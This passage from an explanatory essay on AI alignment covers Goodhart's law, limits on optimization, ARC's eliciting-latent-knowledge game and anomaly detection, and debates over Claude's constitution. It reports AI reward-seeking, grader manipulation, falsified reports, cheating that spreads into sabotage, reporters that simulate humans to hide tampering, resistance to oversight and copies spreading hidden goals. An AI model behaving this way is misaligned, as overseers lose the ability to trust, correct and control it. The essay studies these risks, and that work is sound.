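Another option is to optimize the proxy directly and stop in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop by treating each reward function as a slope across the space of policies. Suppose developers know that the proxy's uphill direction is within an angle θ of the true reward's. A training step within 90° − θ of the proxy's uphill direction then can't lower the true reward. As training runs into the limits of what is possible, its steps turn further from that direction and the proxy rises more slowly. If θ is 30°, developers should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate for the distance moved.

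In small simulated worlds with randomly chosen rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than the developers think, the rule may give no protection.

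This conflicts a little with Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful. Developers can find a safe stopping point if they have a reliable limit on the proxy's error. They could estimate that limit by asking experts to judge a sample of behavior. The limit is a single angle, which is much easier to get right than a definition of human values. But the estimate has to hold for every policy that training could reach, including those nobody has seen.

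The same question comes up in language models after training. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answer must be among the *n*, so any answer's probability of being chosen is at most *n* times its probability in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore satisfies the same limit as a 1% quantilizer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, including best-of-*n*, true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. It introduces an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best setting, and reports that this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking in experiments with little extra computation. The limit on catastrophes still holds past the peak, so a company could sample within a safe limit and still make its chatbot worse. Finding the peak requires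 some information about true quality, because the proxy score keeps rising beyond it.

### What if someone else optimizes harder?

A developer who limits optimization may lose to one who doesn't. A 1% quantilizer rarely takes actions that people almost never take, whereas an unrestricted rival can search for plans nobody would think of. A developer with a true name could optimize as hard as anyone. This seems the best reason to keep looking for exact definitions even if limits work well. But a true name would solve only part of the problem, because a rival could still optimize a bad target.

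One reply is that over-optimizing hurts the people who do it. A company whose chatbot flatters users too much has a worse product, and it can fix this without any agreement with its competitors. Self-interest is a weaker restraint when the damage is rare, late or falls on someone else, and each extra step of optimization may be beneficial until one causes a disaster.

A second reply is that a limited system might be good enough for the tasks that matter most, including ones that reduce the danger from less careful developers. Carey hoped so in 2019 but thought the question was still open. It would take a task where a modest improvement on human performance makes a large difference, and where people had put everything important into either the proxy or their demonstrations. A quantilizer can run much faster than a person, so work that people do well but slowly is a better candidate than work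 that requires a plan no human would produce.

The remaining possibility is a limit that applies to everyone, which Maier and colleagues want for general-purpose AI. They argue that strong optimization could leave people unable to correct their mistake, as well as with a worse product, because human oversight rules out some high-scoring behavior and strong optimization therefore favors systems that resist oversight. If this is right, the limit has to be in place before anyone optimizes that strongly. But a limit for everyone needs a common measure, and both *q* and KL divergence measure distance from a particular starting point. Two companies could report the same divergence even if one began with a model that imitates people and the other with a model it had already optimized heavily.

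## Can a search for counterexamples replace exact definitions?

Researchers found many of the weaknesses in limits on optimization by inventing cases where the limits fail, such as the trading AI that spells out a dangerous program. Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has turned this into a general method. He proposes a training algorithm and looks for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the algorithm.

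A counterexample may be an unlikely story, but it has to be coherent. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less detailed model built from concepts foreign to humans would make his proposal fail in the same way.

Searching for counterexamples is attractive because people can often recognize a failure without being able to define success. If it worked, researchers might not need exact definitions of agency or human values.

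### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they like.

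Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look perfect. But the predictor must have some internal record of the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the builder wants to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

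The builder first suggests training the reporter on cases so simple that people know the answer, hoping it will also answer honestly in harder cases. The breaker responds that the predictor and a human might each model the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has one for what occupies each point in space.

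The builder hopes to get a "direct translator", which checks the predictor's variables for the points inside the vault and reports whether the diamond is there. But training could also produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers. If the video shows a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the simulator because it reproduces them. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 examples, a perfect translator matches 9,990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

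The builder then suggests that one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and supply the correct answers. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits weakness 9, but the observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, so training penalizes it. The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets a perfect score in training but would still miss tampering that no human could understand.

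Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator, unlike a simulator, distinguishes real diamonds from fakes. In *ELK prize results*, ARC describes a reporter that defeats this. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers therefore vary without revealing anything about the diamond.

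### Why unlikely counterexamples count

Christiano and his colleagues count a counterexample even if it treats the AI as a tidy Bayes net, though they admit that real systems will be much messier. They want a strategy that works however far AI develops and whatever it learns. A strategy that works for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone had time to find another. They also doubt that messiness would make it easier to train an honest reporter. Simple cases are also practical because researchers can work through them on paper without waiting for experiments.

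The breaker has to describe a clear failure, in which the AI understands the question but knowingly gives a plainly wrong answer. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running away is a clear case, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not.

This rule lets researchers postpone the problem of ontology shifts. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what a correct translation between two Bayes nets is, or even of why one should exist. They can still refute a strategy by finding a single case where it fails and the right answer is obvious. To prove that a strategy always works, they would need such an account, because the proof must also cover cases where the right answer isn't obvious.

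### Definitions when a plan needs them

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* combines this method with MIRI's search for better concepts. He sees the game as cooperative, because both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad plan, and the builder from rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out many similar plans at once.

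The players begin informally and add detail as a plan survives objections. A narrow technical objection is therefore a good sign, since a breaker who could refute the whole idea would have done so. Eventually, the players need exact definitions of "agent", "optimization" or "values" to judge the next step. Demski thinks these terms need definitions most.

He also doubts that people can solve one part of alignment separately and assume the solution will fit into a larger plan. For example, a measure of goal-directedness based on behavior might help people monitor an AI's actions, but it wouldn't help them find a goal inside a network and replace it. Wentworth takes the opposite approach and looks for bottlenecks that many plans share.

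Demski calls a plan robust if it comes with a safety argument that

- states its assumptions clearly;
- makes as few of them as possible;
- makes each one as plausible as possible;
- contains only sound steps;
- ends in a meaningful guarantee.

An argument that needs several assumptions can be risky even if each one is probably true. If it needs five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. Demski suggests reducing this risk by finding several arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose there are three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, and any two are enough for a complete argument, which gives three possible arguments. Each argument has an 81% chance of resting on true assumptions, but the chance that at least one of them does is 97%.

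Unlike ARC, Demski allows the builder to dismiss a counterexample as too improbable. A plan that fails only when ten coins all land tails has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, which may be too high, but the players can ignore a failure that requires a billion coins to all land tails.

His complaint that true names sound "like magic" makes more sense in this light, although he doesn't explain the phrase. Wentworth sets a very high standard but gives no procedure for meeting it, whereas the game at least shows which definitions a plan needs. A plan for a very powerful AI might still need a definition as strong as Wentworth wants.

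### Does the game lead researchers astray?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also doubts that training targets have to be robust, objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another. He argued that they end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and lose touch with the real problem.

In Turner's example, developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds. A breaker will point out that the AI might learn to care about the reward instead. Turner conjectured that an AI trained first on human data would not yet have a detailed model of its own training. Early rewards would then strengthen its concept of a diamond, so there would be little pressure for it to develop an interest in reward. Turner admitted that this might be wrong but thought that experiments could help settle it. A breaker's objection tends to make people give up on ordinary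 reinforcement learning without asking under what conditions it would work.

Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument, or to run the experiment. He compared the game to a search in which people explore the most promising options first and return to others if they get stuck. He said that people who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing badly. Turner accepted this and said the objection applied to the game as people usually played it.

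They still disagreed about the experiments. Demski doubted that observations of today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. He also suspected that a large enough network would already contain parts that model the training process, so training would have to actively favor the parts that care about diamonds. Turner replied that this second argument would count against every training objective, even a perfect one, which he took as a sign that it was wrong.

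A counterexample that defeats every method can't help anyone choose between them, so Turner has a point. But it can still show what the methods have in common. Here, they all evaluate a network only by its outputs. Demski thought developers would probably need training objectives that depend on the network's internals.

The later experiments on OpenAI's o3 partly support each side. They make the breaker's worry look less speculative, although they didn't test Turner's conjecture about early training. But they are also the kind of evidence Turner had recommended collecting.

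### From counterexamples to explanations

ARC also began to look inside the network. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) returns to the diamond example and proposes explaining why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, then flagging any prediction that has a different explanation. Nobody would have to define tampering or list the ways to do it.

They would, however, have to define what counts as an explanation. Filan (2023), introducing a discussion with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope that a formal account of heuristic reasoning would make it possible to define these anomalies mathematically. Heuristic reasoning here means making a good estimate without a proof, for example by treating two things as independent until there is a reason not to. ARC argued in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that with a formal definition and a way to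 check explanations, finding explanations would become a search problem.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explains why he became skeptical in a series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In one of them, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he writes that it was always "a little fuzzy" what counted as explaining a model well enough. ARC therefore judged explanations by whether they helped to detect anomalies and estimate the probability of very rare behavior.

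*Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) shows how an explanation could help with rare behavior. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with a few million trials in all, and multiply the results. But if the three conditions share a cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

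ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well as random testing, given a short explanation of the particular network. In the first version, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. ARC fixed this by splitting the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and asking about a random context. If *M*(*c*, *x*) is the network's output and *G*(*c*) is the estimate of its average over *x*, the requirement is

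average over *c* of [*G*(*c*) − average over *x* of *M*(*c*, *x*)]² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance of *M*(*c*, *x*).

The estimator may use about as much compute as 1/ε² runs of the network. If ε is 0.01, for example, it has to match the accuracy of 10,000 random tests using a similar amount of compute.

It must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a rough analysis puts its average output at 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the tested inputs and give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless it had an explanation for the pattern. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only when tested, though it seems far too strict for most purposes.

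The best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution's averages, variances and more complicated statistics, without running any inputs through the network. With four layers of 256 units, their best methods had roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computing. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

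The advantage was especially large for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 random tests. That many random tests would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one such event.

But these networks were untrained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable once the network was partly trained.

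### Back to exact definitions?

ARC's plan now depends on several exact definitions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from 2026, describes a process in which developers watch a model during training and record each new structure it learns. They use this record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower the estimate. They need to watch the training because a finished network might be too scrambled for anyone to analyze. The overview lists five ingredients:

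- Estimators exist for random networks, but not yet for most of the cases that matter.
- Methods for recording learned structure are still "half-baked", and ARC has no non-trivial example that it fully understands.
- Methods for real-world data now look like a series of bounded technical questions, but ARC has spent little time on them.
- The target should be a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world, even if it is too slow to use. The overview calls this the most neglected part of the plan.
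- Anomaly detection is optional and mostly on hold, because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

The search for counterexamples led back to exact definitions, though not quite the ones Wentworth started with. ARC is trying to define what it means to explain a computation, and it can test a candidate definition by checking whether the resulting estimates are accurate. Christiano had expected something like this. He compared his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when people's stories about how someone might learn a secret gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security.

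Goodhart's law applies again because the search still needs a target. In ARC's simplest version, other AI systems investigate a model's outputs and decide which are catastrophic. ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool these systems. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of how often they would judge an output catastrophic would then be only a proxy for how often the model does harm.

Christiano discussed this problem in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026). An estimator could answer the question "What is the chance that something would look horribly wrong if I investigated?" This would catch many takeover attempts, but not those that left no trace. To catch those, researchers would need to refer to the causes of their observations, such as the real diamond that normally makes the camera show one. Nearly five years after the original report, Christiano has ideas about how to do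 this but says that no good definition is available.

One commenter doubted that the answer could be found inside a model. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and on other facts about the situation. Even a complete explanation of the model's computation wouldn't show which it was.

### When is the work finished?

A good definition can be useful in many different plans, while a search for counterexamples produces a single plan that has survived so far and a list of failures that later plans must avoid. The list is valuable even if every plan tested fails. For example, the human simulator is a problem for almost any method that trains AI on people's judgments.

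A few successful examples can mislead someone working on a definition, as they did Max Harms with his formula for power. Someone trying hard to break the formula might have found its flaw much sooner. But people who rely on a search for counterexamples can still abandon a good plan because of a danger that would never arise, or accept a bad one because nobody thought of the case where it fails.

Christiano and colleagues would stop when they had either a strategy that seemed to work on paper and was ready for experiments, or a case that defeated every strategy they could think of and made the problem look impossible. Both conditions depend on how well people can think of cases. The attack on HAWK showed that a plan may be less secure than it looks if only people have tried to break it. Developers could also use AI to search for counterexamples.

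A proof is a clearer stopping point, if its definitions are right. ARC's current problem has a clear test, which is whether an estimator beats sampling. ARC has passed this test for some random networks, but Christiano says it can't yet explain even the simplest trained ones. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

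## Can a trained AI be safe without an exact target?

Wentworth's argument assumes that a powerful AI will search for whatever scores best on its target. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build AI that works this way, and that the need for a robust target mostly disappears if they don't.

### Values that steer a search

Turner uses "values" to mean influences on decisions. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it and planning to get some when they're hungry. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably study and do well. These habits don't have to be exact, because nothing is searching for the situation that triggers them most strongly. Turner quoted Wentworth's definition of a true name and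 was fairly confident that nothing in his own brain computes a true name for his values.

Turner's main example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. If he cares about her judgment, he will look for the plan she rates highest, which may be one that fools her, so her judgment has to be right about every plan he can think of. A son who cares about the work itself has no reason to fool her or himself, since neither would get any work done.

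The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to make diamonds. Suppose one plan is to simulate a hostile superintelligence, which would then persuade the AI that this plan yields more diamonds than any other. An AI that looks for the highest-rated plan would choose it. Turner expects an AI that cares about diamonds to predict that this line of thought would lead to fewer diamonds, and so to avoid it. He compares the AI to a man who knows he becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular vacation home, and stays away.

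Such an AI would still make mistakes, because anyone who picks the best-looking option tends to pick one they have overrated. Turner stresses that this effect, called the optimizer's curse, comes in degrees. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors in judging them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will seem 0.85 better than it is, and the best-looking of a billion will seem 6.1 better. People seldom compare more than a few options in ordinary life.

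### Does the search come back?

A planner that looks at only a few options at a time can still consider a great many in total. In Turner's own sketch, the AI takes five suggested changes to its plan, adopts the first it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats this until no suggestion looks like an improvement. If it continues for long enough, it is also searching for whatever it rates most highly. The AI is partly protected because the suggestions come from a model that proposes fairly sensible plans and because it can steer away from thoughts it expects to mislead it. But it can't steer away from a mistake it has no reason to suspect, just as the man in Turner's comparison could not have known to avoid the vacation home on his first visit.

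In practice, the AI's values come from training, where a grader's mistakes can shape what it ends up caring about. Turner thought the grader had to meet a much lower standard than robustness, because its rewards would have to be right only in situations the AI encountered, and only until the AI was smart enough to steer its own training.

Critics answered that perfect values are as unrealistic as a perfect grader. They argued that an AI would manipulate a grader that was wrong enough, and that an AI whose values were wrong enough would fight people for resources for its own inhuman ends. Turner replied that an AI with one critic's current values would do about as well as one with the values that critic would reach after ideal reflection. That may be true of a human's values, but it leaves open how close to human values an AI's training has to get.

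Another commenter thought Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging graders applied to an enormous range of plans. Removing a few examples would hardly affect a grader built from a billion judged examples. If this is right, the range of plans searched matters more than whether the system contains a grader.

In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner called robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. "Extremely hard" looks well supported after so many failed definitions. The claim that robust grading is unnecessary depends on whether training can produce an AI like the child who cares about the work, and experiments can provide some evidence on that.

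### Training on written principles

Developers already train AI without a formal target. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a critique from March 2026, describes the state of the art as writing a document in ordinary language about the personality an AI should have. The critique discusses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models. One of the constitution's two lead authors, Joe Carlsmith, had earlier argued that no procedure for idealizing a person's values is obviously the right one.

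RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model will behave. Anthropic published an earlier constitution in 2023, which drew its principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The training process picked principles from this list to generate data, partly by having an AI judge which answers followed them better. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a character training stage, in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior.

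*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* points out that much of the current text is deliberately vague, so a lot depends on a training process that Anthropic has disclosed little about. The aims a model learns may therefore depend as much on how the judges read the document as on the document itself.

The March critique accepts that language models understand human values well but doubts that their concepts match human ones precisely enough to hold up under optimization. Claude and humans may agree about what is good in today's world, but if a future Claude searches hard for improvements that seem good to it, the results may still look bad to people. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine human oversight but also lets Claude refuse, as a conscientious objector, to help Anthropic with something it thinks is wrong, which the critique considers reckless.

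It also presents the opposing case. Human judgment isn't robust to strong optimization either, and models trained on AI judgments can do better than models trained on human ones, which suggests the values they learn are good enough for ordinary use. A model might even be more reliable than any one person. Suppose morality consists of 100 yes-or-no questions and each person has a 10% chance of getting any given one wrong. Only about 1 person in 38,000 gets them all right. But if people's mistakes are independent, the majority view among 25 people will be wrong on at least one question only about one time in 60,000.

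This doesn't help with mistakes that most people share. It also assumes that people have already considered the questions, whereas a strong search would raise new ones.

The critique recommends more emphasis on corrigibility, so that people can put off deciding whether to trust Claude's judgment over their own. However, it isn't obvious that anyone can train for corrigibility without a true name for it. Human writing may contain few examples of the full disposition, since even children regularly disobey their parents. The constitution asks Claude to put safety first, and the critique takes this wording as a sign that the constitution was written without a true name for corrigibility. Still, the critique calls the constitution's approach reasonable under the circumstances and offers no better one.

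One commenter replied that people who regret the lack of a formal solution have not absorbed the lessons of deep learning, and so keep looking for solutions that don't exist. Another, in the wider discussion of the constitution, defended it as a document for today's Claude, arguing that too much obedience is far riskier than too little for that model. A third pointed out that Anthropic seems to worry that people, possibly including Anthropic itself, might abuse a fully corrigible Claude. These are good reasons not to train for plain obedience in 2026, but they are less reassuring if each model helps to train its successor.

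### Does Goodhart's law describe trained language models?

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that alignment was still hard and unsolved. This began a dispute in which a central question was whether a trained AI can be safe without an exact target. A commenter disagreed with Hubinger, saying that Goodhart's law is effectively a poor description of models that are already more or less aligned.

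The commenter's plan was to have each model evaluate the next one, with plenty of time to think. Developers would train the new model against these evaluations and against probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and would keep updating both. An ordinary proxy stays fixed while the optimizer gets better at exploiting it, but these evaluators would improve along with the model. The commenter listed several assumptions that would be bad news for this view if they were wrong:

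- people need less and less effort to align each new model, in cases they can still check;
- values don't drift arbitrarily far over many generations;
- capabilities grow fairly steadily, with at most one or two larger jumps;
- a model that seems aligned won't produce false safety research without leaving signs in its reasoning.

Suppose drift adds one unit of error in each generation of models, and each generation also inherits some of its predecessor's error. If it inherits half, the total never exceeds 2. If it inherits all of it, the total after 20 generations is 20, and if the inherited error grows by 20% each time, the total is about 187. So a small change in how well models correct one another can determine whether the error levels off or keeps growing.

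The commenter conceded Hubinger's point that developers still rely heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and said this should lower confidence in the plan. A proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models or use weaker ones as stand-ins. The earlier measurements of reward models, where the true score fell as optimization continued, show that Goodhart's law applies to a fixed grader, but they don't test a grader that improves with the model.

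### Which child does reinforcement learning produce?

Turner's two children behave alike as long as the mother judges accurately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward-hacking, where a model gets high reward by unintended means, and reward-seeking, where it works out what would be rewarded and does that. A model that considers faking a test result but decides against it because the grader would notice is behaving as intended for the wrong reason, so it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

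OpenAI's o3 showed one sign of reward-seeking when it broke its promises. Højmark and colleagues ran a larger test on choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. As in the promise experiment, they gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader and another authority, such as users, preferred. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them.

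The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four saved versions of o3, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They measured how far a copy's behavior followed an authority as a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). By this measure, the grader's influence on promise-breaking rose from about 0.75 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

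On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each competing authority as training went on. When neither authority was the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but smaller and more mixed on two of the other evaluations. In a separate task where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the late version's honesty also depended more on its beliefs about the grader.

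Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had each trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, though it had trouble with the version trained to please users. They also tested models that had learned to cheat for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted the style of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and the style of the cheating version by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

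One reader of Højmark and colleagues expected that safety training, which the o3 versions had not received, would tip the balance toward OpenAI's leadership. The reader also found it odd that a model would believe in a strong company policy on quotation marks. But newer models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness that the model never mentioned.

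The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may appear only with more training or in more capable models, or o3's training may have been unusual in some way.

### Why some traits spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose trait selection decomposition, a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. They report testing it on several kinds of reinforcement learning and hope that measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

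*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w*, and *t* is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, then in the simplest case

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *t*) / average of *w*.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers succeed 50% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each update gives successes a weight of 1.5 and failures a weight of 1, the first update raises the trait's frequency to only 20.7%. But if the success rates stay the same, the frequency reaches about 94% after 100 updates, even though nobody rewarded the trait itself.

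The paper first checks the equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality and never on the trait. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, and the equation matched both changes very closely.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that making training more varied, without increasing total compute, favors strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

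Training on varied tasks can make reward-seeking more common than habits that each work for only one kind of task. As a simplified example, suppose reward-seeking starts out one-thousandth as common as each habit, and each training step makes any strategy that works 1% more common. After 1,000 steps on one kind of task, reward-seeking and the habit for that task have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still one-thousandth as common. If developers instead split the 1,000 steps evenly over ten kinds of task, each habit grows only during its own 100 steps, by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it grows by a factor of about 21,000 and becomes nearly eight times as common as any one habit.

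This is awkward for developers, because variety is also the usual remedy when models learn the wrong lesson from narrow training. But the calculation applies to other traits besides reward-seeking. Honesty, for example, would spread the same way if it earned reward in every kind of task.

### When good behavior generalizes

There is some evidence that developers can use this. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations in areas including health, science and education. The situations were designed to develop traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility. The trained models scored better than a model given the same amount of computing on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial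 pressure.

This is the best evidence here for Turner's side, because Jagadeesh and colleagues had no formal definition of any of these traits. But it doesn't show which kind of child they had trained, because a reward-seeking model that recognized the benchmarks as tests of good behavior could also do well on them. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that, and report that GPT-5.5 could treat their setup as a test. Repeating their experiment on models trained for beneficial traits would be more informative than another benchmark.

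Bad behavior can generalize too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. The study found three remedies: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to be generally deceptive. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the cheating in open models but found the wider misalignment much less consistently. How training generalizes seems to depend on details that developers can partly control but can't yet predict well.

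### Much stronger optimization

These experiments can show which way training is pushing a model and whether a remedy weakens that push. They provide much less evidence about what the model would do if it could search far more widely than its testers. The adversarial pressure in the tests came from outside the model, whereas the concern in the March critique is what a model will find when it looks for improvements by its own standards. A model could resist every attempt to manipulate it and still have concepts that fail in unfamiliar cases.

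Turner's argument also requires an AI's good values to keep guiding its behavior as it becomes more capable. He expects an AI to protect what it cares about, but an AI that cares about approval may have nothing stable to protect once nobody is grading it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a copy of such an AI might adopt an ambitious long-term goal while working and pass it to other copies through shared memory. This might need to happen only once. If the chance is one in a billion per task and the copies do a billion tasks a day, it will happen about once a day, and tests on a few thousand tasks would almost certainly miss it.
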